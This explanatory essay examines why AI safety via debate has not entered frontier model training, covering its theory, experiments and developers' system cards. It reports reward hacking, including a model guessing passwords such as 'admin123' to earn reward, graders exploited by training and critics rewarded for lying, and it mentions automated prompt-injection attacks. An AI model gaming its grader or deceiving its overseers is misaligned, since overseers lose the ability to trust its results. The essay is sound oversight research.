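# Why AI safety via debate has not entered frontier model training

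## How debate is meant to train a model

AI safety via debate is a method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Two copies of a model argue over an answer, a judge reads the argument and picks a winner, and both copies learn from the verdict as a reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while working at OpenAI. No developer of frontier models, the most capable of their day, has publicly described using it to train a released model. Companies leave much out of their public documents, so a developer may have tried it without saying so. The absence of any public account still needs explaining, because debate is older than ChatGPT and the main competing methods have become routine.

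### Where the reward comes from

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then adjust it in post-training, much of which is reinforcement learning. The model makes an attempt, receives a numerical score called a reward, and is changed so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* illustrates this loop with a thermostat that has to hold a room at 70°F. At first it switches the heater on and off at random. Heating a cold room earns more reward than heating a warm one, so after many attempts the thermostat learns a sensible rule for when to heat, called a *policy*. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, the situation is a prompt, and the action is an entire reply, which usually receives a single reward.

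In symbols, training looks for the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π, π₀)

Here x is the prompt, y is the reply and r is the reward. The second term penalizes drifting too far from the starting model π₀, and β sets its weight. Common methods differ mainly in what supplies r.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people say which of two replies they prefer. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences and uses its score as r. OpenAI's InstructGPT established this approach in 2022. According to Lambert, its developers used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning that followed.

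Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the human raters with a language model. This is far cheaper, and it changes the kind of error in the reward. Manning's *Synthetic Data*, the publisher's summary of a chapter in the same textbook, gives the rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while AI labels are consistent but more biased. Bias is more dangerous here because random errors tend to average out over many samples, but a policy can learn to exploit systematic ones. When it does, the judge's score rises while real performance stalls or falls. This is called judge overoptimisation, a form of reward hacking.

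Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses an automatic check instead of an evaluator's opinion. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name, keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a check that gives a fixed reward if the answer is verifiably correct and zero otherwise. For mathematics, the check compares the final answer with a known one, and for code it runs unit tests. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) points out that there would be little reason to use judges if every task had such a check. But summaries of long documents, open-ended research and questions of value have none, so the reward has to come from a person or a model that may not be able to judge the answer well.

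### The 2018 proposal

Irving and colleagues began from that last difficulty. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image, and a model can learn by imitating them. Other tasks are too hard to demonstrate but easy to assess. Few people could steer a robot with an unfamiliar body through a backflip, for example, but anyone can see whether it landed one. For still harder tasks, an answer may have flaws too subtle for a person to notice. A second system could point out a flaw, but its criticism might itself be flawed, and so might the reply to that criticism. In a debate, the systems continue this exchange until they reach a statement that the person can judge.

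Two debaters see the same question and each states an answer, though the two answers may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads everything and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "choose the debater who said the most useful true thing." One debater's gain in reward is the other's loss.

Irving and colleagues give the example of a question about where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali. A judge who stopped there would choose Bali because it sounds warmer. The first debater then objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, so the judge leans back towards Alaska until the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows this single line of objections instead of listing every consideration. If both debaters are strong, one of them running out of replies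 is some evidence about all the lines they chose not to pursue. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where a novice cannot assess a champion's move but can count the score once two champions have played to the end.

Debate as a training method depends on the central claim of "AI safety via debate", that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If this is true, a debater who lies will tend to lose to one who exposes the lie, and training should push both towards honesty. The hope is that honest play is the game's equilibrium, where neither player could do better by changing strategy alone, and that training can get close to it. An analogy with complexity theory gives this hope some formal support, but the paper treats the claim as an empirical one that could be true for some questions and judges and false for others.

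The proposed way to get there is self-play, the technique behind the strongest Go and chess programs. One set of weights plays both sides, so the opponent stays about as strong as the player as both improve. Human judges would be too slow for the number of debates this takes, so Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict human verdicts and judge most of the debates. This model would serve the same purpose as the reward model in RLHF, but it would judge arguments instead of replies.

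*AI safety via debate* also gives a reason why developers might not adopt the method. Playing the game well could take up capacity that a model would otherwise use to know the answer. Debate would then produce weaker systems than competing methods, and "debate is less likely to be used." But the paper also suggests that looking for objections to one's own view is a good way to think, so a model trained to do it might be no weaker.

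### The image experiment

Language models in 2018 could not debate well enough to be worth judging, so the paper's one reported experiment uses images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The judge is a small neural network that was trained beforehand to classify a digit from a few random nonzero pixels and was not trained further. Its accuracy without a debate was 59.4% with six pixels and 48.2% with four.

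In the debate, both players see the whole image, but the judge sees only the pixels they reveal. Each player names a digit, and then they take turns revealing one pixel at a time. They can choose misleading pixels but cannot fake a pixel's value. The player whose digit the judge rates more likely wins. The researchers made one player honest and the other a liar, ran the debate for each of the nine wrong digits the liar could name, and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of the nine succeeded. The honest player still won on 88.9% of images with six pixels revealed and 85.2% with four.

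A good part of that margin came from making the liar commit to one false digit at the start. In a second version, the liar named no digit in advance and won whenever the judge guessed wrong. The honest player's win rate then fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. When the honest player also had to move first with four pixels, it won 51.0% of the time, hardly better than the judge's accuracy on random pixels.

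The results support the central claim, but in a favorable setting, because a revealed pixel, unlike a sentence, cannot be false. They are also little evidence about training, since only the judge was trained. A search program stood in for debaters that training had already made nearly perfect. It had full access to the judge and chose each move by trying 10,000 continuations. The paper left the question of whether reinforcement learning could produce such debaters for later work.

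### Training, and debates that train nothing

The question stayed open for years, partly because "debate" came to cover two different activities. Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models. They called alignment "a training-time problem" because it is hard to repair a model's behaviour and incentives afterwards. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes the intended mechanism: a debater cannot get away with a claim that its opponent can convincingly refute, so a model trained to win should stop making such claims. The benefit is this change in the model's behaviour. Inference-time debate, in which two finished models argue, gives a judge more to read but does not update the models' weights.

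Most of the later experiments are of this second kind. In a large one, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues used nine tasks and about five million model calls. They state that the study offers no direct evidence about debate as a training protocol. They wanted to check how debates behave at inference time before training debaters, which is reasonable. But they also note that the theory guarantees accurate supervision only after the debaters have converged in training. Debaters that have only been prompted have not begun that process, so inference-time results, good or bad, are weaker evidence about the 2018 proposal than they seem.

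Few training runs have used debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites Arnesen and colleagues (2024), Wells and colleagues (2026), and the 2026 Google DeepMind paper on reward hacking. The DeepMind paper adds a 2023 effort by Radhakrishnan.

### One round, with numbers

In each round of training in the DeepMind team's set-up, one debater, here called the proposer, answers a question, and the other, the critic, attacks the answer. Both debaters are the same model with different prompts. The judge is a weaker model whose weights never change.

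Suppose the question is how many positive divisors 360 has. The proposer factorises 360 as 2³ × 3² × 5, multiplies 4 by 3 by 2 and answers 24, which is correct. The critic objects that the solution never explains where the 4, the 3 and the 2 come from. The training program then gives the question, the solution and the objection to the judge eight times, because a language model's verdict can vary between samples. Six votes go to the proposer and two to the critic, so the proposer's reward is 6/8, or 0.75, and the critic's is 0.25. The two rewards always add up to 1. Subtracting a half from each gives +0.25 and −0.25, so the game is equivalent to the zero-sum game in the original proposal.

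A single reward is of little use for training until there is another to compare it with. Suppose that on a second attempt at the same question, the proposer multiplies the exponents themselves and answers 6. The critic points out that 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8 are already seven divisors, and only one vote in eight goes to the proposer, so that attempt gets a reward of 0.125. The update makes solutions like the first more likely and solutions like the second less likely. It also trains the critic's side of the same model to favor the counterexample, which received 0.875, over the complaint about a missing explanation, which received much less.

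An RLVR check would have given the two attempts 1 and 0. Plain RLAIF would have asked the judge to assess each solution without a critique. In the objective above, debate makes the reward for a reply depend on the best attack the model itself can make against it. This is meant to stop the proposer from learning to give whatever replies fool the judge.

A critic in this arrangement gets more reward whenever the judge rejects the solution, even when the solution is right. In the example, its quibble about 24 still earned a quarter of the reward. In the 2018 game, by contrast, both debaters choose their answers and may agree, so neither has to defend anything false.

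Almost all of this is discarded after training. Irving and colleagues note that a deployed system can stop after stating its answer. Brown-Cohen and Kenton say the same of their version in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post named after the paper. They keep the proposer's first response and discard the critic and any rebuttals. They compare the critic to a motivated defence attorney, and accept that it may lie as long as the proposer's first answer is correct and aligned. Users would never see a debate or wait for one, because the extra work would happen during training. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes an exception, in which debates and retraining continue during deployment to keep the model from drifting.

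### What counts as success

Whether debate works depends on the baseline it is compared with. In *consultancy*, a single model argues unopposed for an answer. Michael and colleagues assigned their consultant the wrong answer half the time and presented the arrangement as a worst case of RLHF, in which a rater faces a persuasive expert who cannot be trusted. In *direct judging*, the judge grades an answer without hearing any argument. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses this baseline. Kenton and colleagues used a similar one in 2024, in which the judge answered the question alone.

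Consultancy is easier to beat than direct judging, as the 2024 team concede, because half of the consultant's arguments are for something false. Beating it shows that an opponent protects the judge from a misleading advocate, but not that the judge needed an advocate at all. A developer deciding whether to build a debate system would care more about the comparison with direct judging, which is the cheaper alternative.

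Studies also differ in whose accuracy they measure. *Judge accuracy* is how often the verdict is right. *Proposer accuracy* is how often the trained model's own answer is right, and it matters most to a developer because only that answer is used in deployment. High judge accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for improving the proposer. For example, a harsh judge might give correct solutions three votes in eight and wrong ones one vote in eight. By majority it rejects everything, so if the proposer is right 70% of the time, judge accuracy is only 30%. But if reward is proportional to votes, correct solutions still earn three times as much as wrong ones, so training favors them. Another judge could be right 95% of the time but accept any solution containing a certain confident phrase. If the phrase is rare at first, the flaw barely affects judge accuracy, but training may then teach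 the proposer to use the phrase in every reply.

For this reason, the 2026 DeepMind team say they aim to make the proposer more accurate rather than the judge better informed, and they track the judge's performance separately to catch hacking. Earlier training work targeted the judge's accuracy instead, and Arnesen and colleagues reported that self-play improved it on reading questions. The experimenters told each debater which answer to defend, so the debaters chose no answers of their own and proposer accuracy could not be measured.

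## What developers' published training accounts describe

Developers describe their training mainly in system cards and technical reports. A system card, also called a model card, accompanies a released model and mostly reports test results, with only a short summary of how the developer trained the model. Developers that release their models' weights often publish a technical report, which explains more of the training recipe. The training summaries in Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's cards mention human preferences, automatic checks and model graders in very uneven detail, but none mentions debate.

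### The reward sources each developer names

Anthropic gives the most informative account. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes post-training as aimed at the values in Claude's constitution, a document that sets out how Anthropic's models should behave. Crowd workers helped by choosing between replies, as in RLHF. In reinforcement learning, the grader may be a language model or a fixed rule. The summary of training presents the constitution as a goal but does not explain how it affects the reward.

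The same card reviews what went wrong with some of these rewards. In part of the training, the model operated a graphical desktop, and a few tasks opened on a login screen without supplying a password, so the model earned reward for guessing common ones such as "admin123". When Anthropic audited its computer-use tasks, around half either rewarded hacking or made it possible, and the company removed them from future runs until it could improve them. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful difference between the training section of that model's card and those of earlier cards.

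OpenAI discloses less about rewards. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that OpenAI's models learn to reason through reinforcement learning, but its summary of training does not identify what supplies the reward. OpenAI also trains the model on examples of how to apply its Model Spec, a written statement of intended behaviour, and penalises cheating and unauthorised actions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions improvements to "our grading during reinforcement learning" without describing the graders, so the phrase could refer to a rubric grader or a debate.

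The card does describe one adversarial method, in which an automated attacker called GPT-Red writes malicious instructions, for example ones hidden in a web page, and OpenAI trains the model to resist them while still finishing legitimate tasks. The model's success rate against indirect attacks of this kind rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. GPT-Red tries to make the model misbehave rather than argue to a judge that an answer is wrong, so this is not debate. But at least one frontier developer already trains released models against an artificial opponent.

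Google's accounts are brief. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, the post-training data included instruction examples, reinforcement learning data and human preference data. The earlier *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* describes "novel reinforcement learning techniques" that use multi-step reasoning and theorem-proving data. The mention of theorem proving suggests that rewards came from an automatic check, but the card does not identify their source. Both models predate Gemini 4, so the cards are weaker evidence about how Google trains models now.

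The evidence on Chinese developers is second-hand. Elasky and colleagues cite 2025 reports from Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, and from Alibaba's Qwen team to support the statement that post-training in areas such as creative writing relies largely on expert labels and ratings by language models. They add that attempts to make model ratings more reliable often bring back human experts to design rubrics and select data. Lambert briefly summarizes 26 technical reports on reasoning models from 2025, many of them Chinese. None of the summaries mentions debate, but summaries that short leave out a great deal.

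### How a written standard becomes a reward

Any debate system would have to improve on existing graders, such as rubric graders, which score answers against a written list of criteria. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) describes one. The work was research, not training for a released model, but Benton works at Anthropic and the models included Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku's task was to read a proposal for an AI alignment project and write a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment. No automatic check can score such a plan.

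The researchers used a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, instead of a human as the expert that set the standard. Opus read a small set of plans and earlier gradings of them, then wrote a rubric explaining which qualities matter, how to weigh them and how to assign a grade. The researchers generated ten candidate prompts this way and combined the three whose scores agreed best with the expert's.

Haiku itself then graded each plan. It received the proposal, the plan and the rubric, reasoned about the plan in writing, and scored it. Because scores vary between attempts, the researchers repeated the grading and took the average. Suppose three gradings of a plan give 62, 70 and 66, which average 66. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares this with the average for all the plans Haiku wrote for the same proposal. If that average is 58, the update makes plans like this one more likely, and would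 make a plan that scored 50 less likely.

A principle-based grader can instead compare replies. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model chooses between two replies using a written principle, such as to prefer the less harmful one. The developer then trains a reward model on these choices, as it would on human choices in RLHF.

Both kinds of grader can only credit or penalize what they detect. If a plan proposes a control group that sounds sensible but could never be assembled, a rubric that requires controls will not help a grader that misses the problem. Ye and Benton found that training quickly exploited such weaknesses. The expert's score for Haiku's plans rose at first but began to fall within a few hundred steps of training against the grader. Even when the researchers stopped each round of training around the peak, rubrics recovered only about 35% of the improvement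 that training directly on the expert's scores would have given. A plain prompt with no tailored rubric did about as well, at 39%. Rubrics helped more when a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, wrote short stories, recovering up to 35% of the improvement, compared with 8% for the plain prompt.

Retraining the grader worked much better than rewriting its instructions. When the researchers repeatedly fine-tuned the grader on new feedback from the expert, they recovered the full improvement in both settings. For Haiku, this took about a tenth as many expert gradings as direct training, and for Qwen, a third as many. A developer that finds its grader is being exploited therefore has a fairly simple remedy, as long as it has an expert who can still tell good answers from bad.

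Debate would add a critic's objection to what the grader reads. A critic can point out a flaw specific to one answer, such as a plan whose control group cannot exist, whereas a rubric applies the same standard to thousands of answers. Ye and Benton associate debate with answers too difficult for any human to supervise, and their own method with answers that experts could judge but not quickly enough. If they are right, debate has a strong competitor wherever experts can check a sample of answers, and the case for it is strongest where they cannot.

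### How much the silence shows

A developer's silence about debate is stronger evidence that it doesn't use debate if it would be likely to mention using it. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer trains with debate. If a developer using debate would mention it 30% of the time, silence lowers the estimate to about 15%. If the developer would mention it 90% of the time, the estimate falls to about 2%.

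The Google and OpenAI cards are closer to the first case. A developer could truthfully describe a debate as "reinforcement learning" or "grading". Lists in these documents may also be incomplete. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, which assesses how much Google discloses, marked the company's data acquisition methods "Not disclosed", partly because the words "for example" left it unclear whether Google had described all of its methods. That assessment concerned data, not rewards, but the same doubt applies to a card that lists what post-training "included".

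Regulatory disclosures do not supply the missing information either. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published under the EU AI Act, covers the types and quantities of training data, which a developer can disclose without explaining how it scored the model's attempts.

Commercial secrecy is another reason to read these accounts cautiously. Before publishing its card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic asked an earlier Claude model to check whether the alignment section was fair. In its published instructions to that model, Anthropic said that it does not want to disclose "competitively sensitive information". A reward method that gave Anthropic an advantage over its rivals could well count as such information. Lambert similarly warns that a technical report may omit a technique that its authors used.

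Anthropic's review of its training mentions no debate episodes, and this omission is more informative than some others. The review covers how often the model thinks about its grader, cheats, or lies about its work. Debate would add episodes in which a critic earns reward for attacking correct solutions, possibly with false claims, so a review of lying during training would have good reason to mention them.

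The history of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) also suggests that a successful method would be hard to keep secret once many developers used it. According to Lambert, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were the first models to use RLVR successfully, and the rest of the industry soon prioritized it. Many developers then published their recipes. If debate had spread as widely, some of the more open developers would probably have described it. This is evidence against widespread use, but much weaker evidence against quiet use by one company.

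In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google called their results "a positive empirical update on the feasibility of debate training" and said the work was, to their knowledge, the first of its kind. They would be unlikely to write this if they knew that Google already trained its released models with debate. They may not know about every Gemini training run, and confidentiality could limit what they write, but their wording is still better evidence about Google than a model card that doesn't mention debate.

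Judging by these documents, debate is unlikely to be a standard part of frontier training. A company could still have tried it on part of one model's training, or abandoned a trial without publishing the result.

### What would count as adoption

A developer has adopted debate if a model it releases learned from a judge's verdicts on arguments between opposing models, and if those verdicts also rewarded the debaters. Debate need not supply all the reward. For example, a developer could use it only for summaries of long documents and keep unit tests for code and human preferences for tone. A developer's statement in a system card or technical report that it trained a model this way would be sufficient evidence of adoption.

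A developer could also adopt debate partially by prompting two finished models to argue over pairs of answers, recording a judge's verdicts, and training a reward model on them. The released model would then learn from debates, but the critic would never get better at finding flaws, which is half of what the 2018 proposal was meant to achieve. Critic models such as OpenAI's CriticGPT and its code reviewer do not count as debate training, because they have no opponent whose reward depends on the same verdict. A product that uses debate at inference time to answer a user's question does not count either.

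The DeepMind team's run also falls outside the definition, even though it used a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model and updated all of its weights. Kenton and colleagues trained on one collection of competition-style mathematics problems. They chose mathematics because known answers let them measure whether the judge was fooled, so the run tested debate on problems where a developer could use RLVR instead. Nothing in the paper connects the resulting weights to a released model.

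A method also has to meet more requirements in production training than in an experiment. The model has to learn many kinds of task at once, and improving it on one may make it worse at another. The developer has to decide whether the benefit justifies extra computing and engineering that could be used for something else. Researchers can show that debate works on a capable model without anyone having made that decision.

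### Why the DeepMind team expects more model judges

Model judges already supply part of the reward in frontier training. Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind write in their paper that RLAIF could become a dominant method of post-training on tasks without known answers. In the accompanying blog post, members of the team call language model judgements "likely to become an increasingly important aspect of frontier RL training."

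The team's main reason is that few tasks can be fully checked. Unit tests can show that code runs, but not that another programmer could maintain it, and they are unreliable if the model has found a way to edit them. Human review is too slow when one attempt at a task runs to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The team therefore expects developers to use current models to judge the training of the next generation, while people write the rules, audit the results and revise the process. They suspect that a model trained strongly enough will find the flaws in any fixed judge, however intelligent, unless something in the training prevents it.

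These researchers develop debate, so they have a stake in the problem it is meant to solve. But their forecast about model judges does not depend on debate working, and Ye and Benton saw the same kind of exploitation while working on a different solution. Anthropic's review gives further reason to take the forecast seriously. At the start of reinforcement learning, the model already reasoned about a grader in most of its long coding tasks, although the prompts did not mention one. By the end of training, it did so about 5% of the time on tasks meant to teach good behaviour. Anthropic does not think the model was exploiting the grader in most of these cases, but it reports that in computer-use tasks, model-based classifiers often cannot tell whether an action counts as reward hacking.

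## What the theory promises and what it assumes

A judge that cannot assess an answer may still be able to decide who wins an argument about it. "AI Safety via Debate" (2018) makes this idea precise with an analogy to complexity theory. In the analogy, the judge is a simple computer program, and the problem is to determine how hard a question it can settle when two perfect debaters argue in front of it.

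### How a weak judge can settle a hard question

Irving and colleagues modeled the human judge as a polynomial-time program, H, and gave the debaters unlimited computing power. A program runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube.

Without help, H can answer only the questions in the class P, which are those that polynomial-time programs can solve. If one debater may hand it a piece of evidence, H can also settle questions in NP, whose solutions may be hard to find but are easy to check, like a completed sudoku. With an opponent present, the proposer needs a statement x that survives every possible reply y:

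∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

Here q is the question, ∃ means "there is", ∀ means "for every", and 1 means that the judge sides with the proposer. Each further turn adds another ∃ or ∀. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal debaters can lead a suitable judge to the right answer on any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time. The proof is short because a standard theorem turns every PSPACE problem into a formula of this alternating kind.

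Irving and colleagues illustrate the result by counting primes. In a small version of their example, the proposer says there are 7 primes from 1 to 16, when there are actually 6. It must then say how many lie in each half of the range, and the critic picks a half where the count is wrong.

| Range in dispute | Proposer's claim | How the proposer splits it | Critic challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 primes | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
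| 9–16 | 3 primes | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 primes | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 prime | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

The judge checks that each split adds up and that 15 is 3 × 5, so the proposer loses. If the proposer had answered 6 and split the ranges honestly, the critic would have found no false half to challenge. Doubling the range adds one round, so a dispute about all the numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰ takes about a hundred rounds. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) strengthens the result by showing that the judge needs only O(log n) steps for any problem that debate can decide, where n is the size of the input, so doubling the input adds a fixed number of steps.

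The critic won because it knew which half's count was false. With 16 numbers it can count them itself, but with 2¹⁰⁰ it would need to know the true count for each half, and the theorem assumes it does. Irving and colleagues called their complexity arguments "analogies only" and did not expect real models to achieve all of PSPACE.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

That assumption failed when people tried the game. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates about physics questions with human debaters and judges. They kept revising the rules to stop dishonest debaters from dodging questions or changing what they had meant. For example, they added cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of its opponent saved when the opponent made a statement. One dishonest tactic, which they named the obfuscated argument, still worked after all the revisions.

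Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number with 2,048 binary digits. Fast tests show that it is not prime but do not reveal its factors, which are far too hard for either debater to find. Suppose a dishonest proposer claims that the number is prime. A composite number always has a factor no larger than its square root, so the proposer splits the claim in two: there is no factor below some number X, and there is none between X and the square root. Both debaters know that the argument is wrong, but neither knows which half is false. If the halves are equally likely to contain the factor, the critic has to guess. The chance that it guesses correctly in each of the first ten rounds is one in 1,024, and it would take about a thousand rounds to reach a single number that the judge could test by division. The debate therefore almost always ends at a true statement, and the dishonest proposer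 wins.

The judge could refuse to trust any long argument that depends on every step, but this would also defeat honest debaters. An honest proposer may need a thousand steps to support a true conclusion, and a dishonest critic can reply that one of them must be wrong but that it cannot tell which. Almost any step the judge checks will be right, whether the argument is sound or contains a flaw.

Barnes and Christiano doubted that the factoring example would fool a judge in practice, since the honest debater could explain that factoring is hard and that failing to find a factor means little. The physics arguments worried them more. In these, a dishonest debater would repeatedly choose a sub-claim that was about 50% likely to be true if its answer was wrong, and argue from it. As far as they could tell, this worked for every physics question they were studying. Honest arguments were not easy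 to tell apart from these. They ran to around 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a single claim to favor the honest side.

This evidence is informal, and Barnes and Christiano had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. But they concluded that, in theory, if the debaters have only polynomial time, debate can establish only answers in the class MA, which resembles NP but lets the checker use randomness. In practice, the argument has to be short enough for a debater to write out in full.

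### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents a debate protocol that works within that limit. The proposer writes out its entire argument, the critic names one step that it believes is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. To argue that RSA-2048 is prime by ruling out factors, a proposer would have to write out a check of every possible divisor, which it could never finish.

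"Doubly efficient" means the work is feasible for both the honest debater and the judge. The honest debater wins with polynomial effort even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is.

People do not always agree, so the paper has a second version in which the proposer states probabilities. Suppose the proposer is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and it excludes one, claiming that a rater would find a clear methodological flaw in it with probability 3/4. If the critic objects, human raters assess the study, and the proposer wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 3/4. This version requires that small shifts in human judgement do not change the final answer much. The number of judgements needed grows with K², where K measures that sensitivity. Even a constant number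 of judgements can be large. With K = 1, the published formula gives about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. Researchers rarely try to keep such figures low in proofs like this, so a practical version could probably use far fewer.

The main drawback is that the guarantee covers only questions for which a model can write an argument that a patient person could check from start to finish. The prime-counting game was attractive because it did not require such a written argument.

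### Asking the critic for probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the short dispute and makes the critic's job easier. The proposer, here called the prover, still breaks its claim into sub-claims. The critic, or estimator, only has to give the probability that each sub-claim is true, rather than find the false one. The proposer then picks a sub-claim and bets that the critic's probability is too high or too low. The proposer's reward depends on the size of the error and on whether it got the direction right. Later rounds test the critic's estimates against its estimates for smaller claims, and the final round tests them against human judgement.

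Suppose the proposer divides the possible factors of RSA-2048 into ten ranges and claims that all ten are empty. The critic knows that one of them must contain the factor, but not which one, so it gives each a 90% chance of being empty. The proposer doesn't know which one either. If it picks a range and bets that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten. Its average gain is zero, so it no longer benefits from hiding the flaw.

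The paper proves two guarantees. The first is that an honest proposer can earn a positive average reward against any critic, as long as it can answer every sub-claim and its argument is *stable*. The second is that for any dishonest proposer, some critic can keep the proposer's average reward low, using effort that the paper describes as comparable. The second guarantee needs neither condition, so an unstable argument fails safely, meaning that the proposer loses even if it is right.

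An argument is stable if small errors in its parts cause only small errors in its conclusion. If each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion should change with probability at most ρε, for some small number ρ. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that a majority do. The claim fails only if at least a quarter of the favourable studies are wrong, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 5% chance of being wrong, the majority changes with probability at most 20%. In a proof with 100 steps that must all hold, ρ is 100, and a 5% chance of error in each step gives a bound above 100%, which is useless. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore suggest leaving mathematical sub-claims to a proof checker such as Lean and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

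The guarantee against dishonesty holds only on average over many questions, not for each one. The size of the critic grows with 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of sub-claims at each level, so ten sub-claims contribute a factor of about a billion. The proof shows that a good critic exists, but the procedure that constructs it "cannot be run", because every step needs the correct answers. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the earlier version's definition of stability.

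Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, improve on several of these points for the same class of problems. In their protocol, the critic can win at once by showing that an argument is too sensitive to errors, which would defeat the RSA-2048 argument because one non-empty range overturns it. Otherwise the critic samples a sub-claim at random, with probabilities that depend on the argument. If a proposer claims that two thirds of studies support a conclusion when a majority do not, it must be lying about at least a sixth of all studies, so checking a random study that it calls favourable exposes a lie at least a quarter of the time. Over three levels of debate, the chance of exposing a lie is at least 1 in 64, and repeating the debate raises it. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box.

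Li and colleagues also improve on the 2025 game's equilibrium. In that game, the proposer commits to a strategy and the critic then finds the best response to it, which is called a Stackelberg equilibrium. In the newer game, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the opponent does. Li and colleagues argue that this should make training much more stable, since a critic does not have to keep adapting to each new kind of lie.

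### From an equilibrium to a reward function

Designers of reward functions can draw some practical lessons from these results, such as letting a critic express doubt without locating the flaw and penalising arguments that one small error would overturn. But each theorem applies only to a specific set of rules, and the DeepMind training run described earlier, in which a judge voted on a solution and an objection, used neither the doubly-efficient nor the prover-estimator protocol.

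Even with the right rules, the reward for honesty may be small. With ρ = 4 and a depth of three, the 2025 theorem guarantees an honest proposer an average reward of only 1/256, on a scale where the last round alone can add up to 1. Training would have to detect that advantage despite noise in the judge's verdicts.

The theorems also describe where perfect players end up, but they don't establish where gradient training will, which is what a developer needs to know. Game theory offers only partial support for the 2018 hope that self-play would approach an equilibrium and stay near it. In a learning rule called fictitious play, each player responds to the average of its opponent's past behaviour. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average of all past play then converges to equilibrium, but the latest strategy need not. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the players may keep switching between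 rock, paper and scissors while their averages approach one third each. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) concludes that the last checkpoint of such a run can be the worst one. A developer would normally want to release a single late checkpoint, not an average of all the checkpoints.

*Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) proves that a naive version of GRPO learns nothing from a symmetric zero-sum game. If one output serves both players and earns +0.25 in one role, it earns −0.25 in the other, and the two updates cancel exactly. Separate copies of the model, or separate averages for the two roles, avoid the problem.

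Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, object that earlier theory mostly assumed debaters who already know how the judge will rule. In their model, debaters have to learn this from verdicts. Their example is a game with two possible answers and two possible arguments, in which a quarter of runs begin with a wrong answer and a refutable argument. In those runs, if the critic always gives the one reply that fails, the proposer keeps winning and never corrects itself. The example is less worrying than it looks, because a critic trained by reinforcement learning would probably try the other reply eventually and find that it wins. Still, it shows that a proposer's high reward is weak evidence that its answer is right unless its critic has explored other replies.

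Their result about mistaken judges is harder to dismiss, because model judges do make errors and a trained critic may learn to cause them. In ordinary online learning, a learner whose labels are sometimes wrong can eventually approach the error rate of those labels. For debate, Lechner and colleagues construct cases where a perfect judge allows at most d mistakes, but k wrong verdicts cause a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. If d is 20, a handful of wrong verdicts could cause a large number of mistakes. This holds even when the debaters cooperate, which in some of their examples works far better than competing. These are worst cases in small artificial games.

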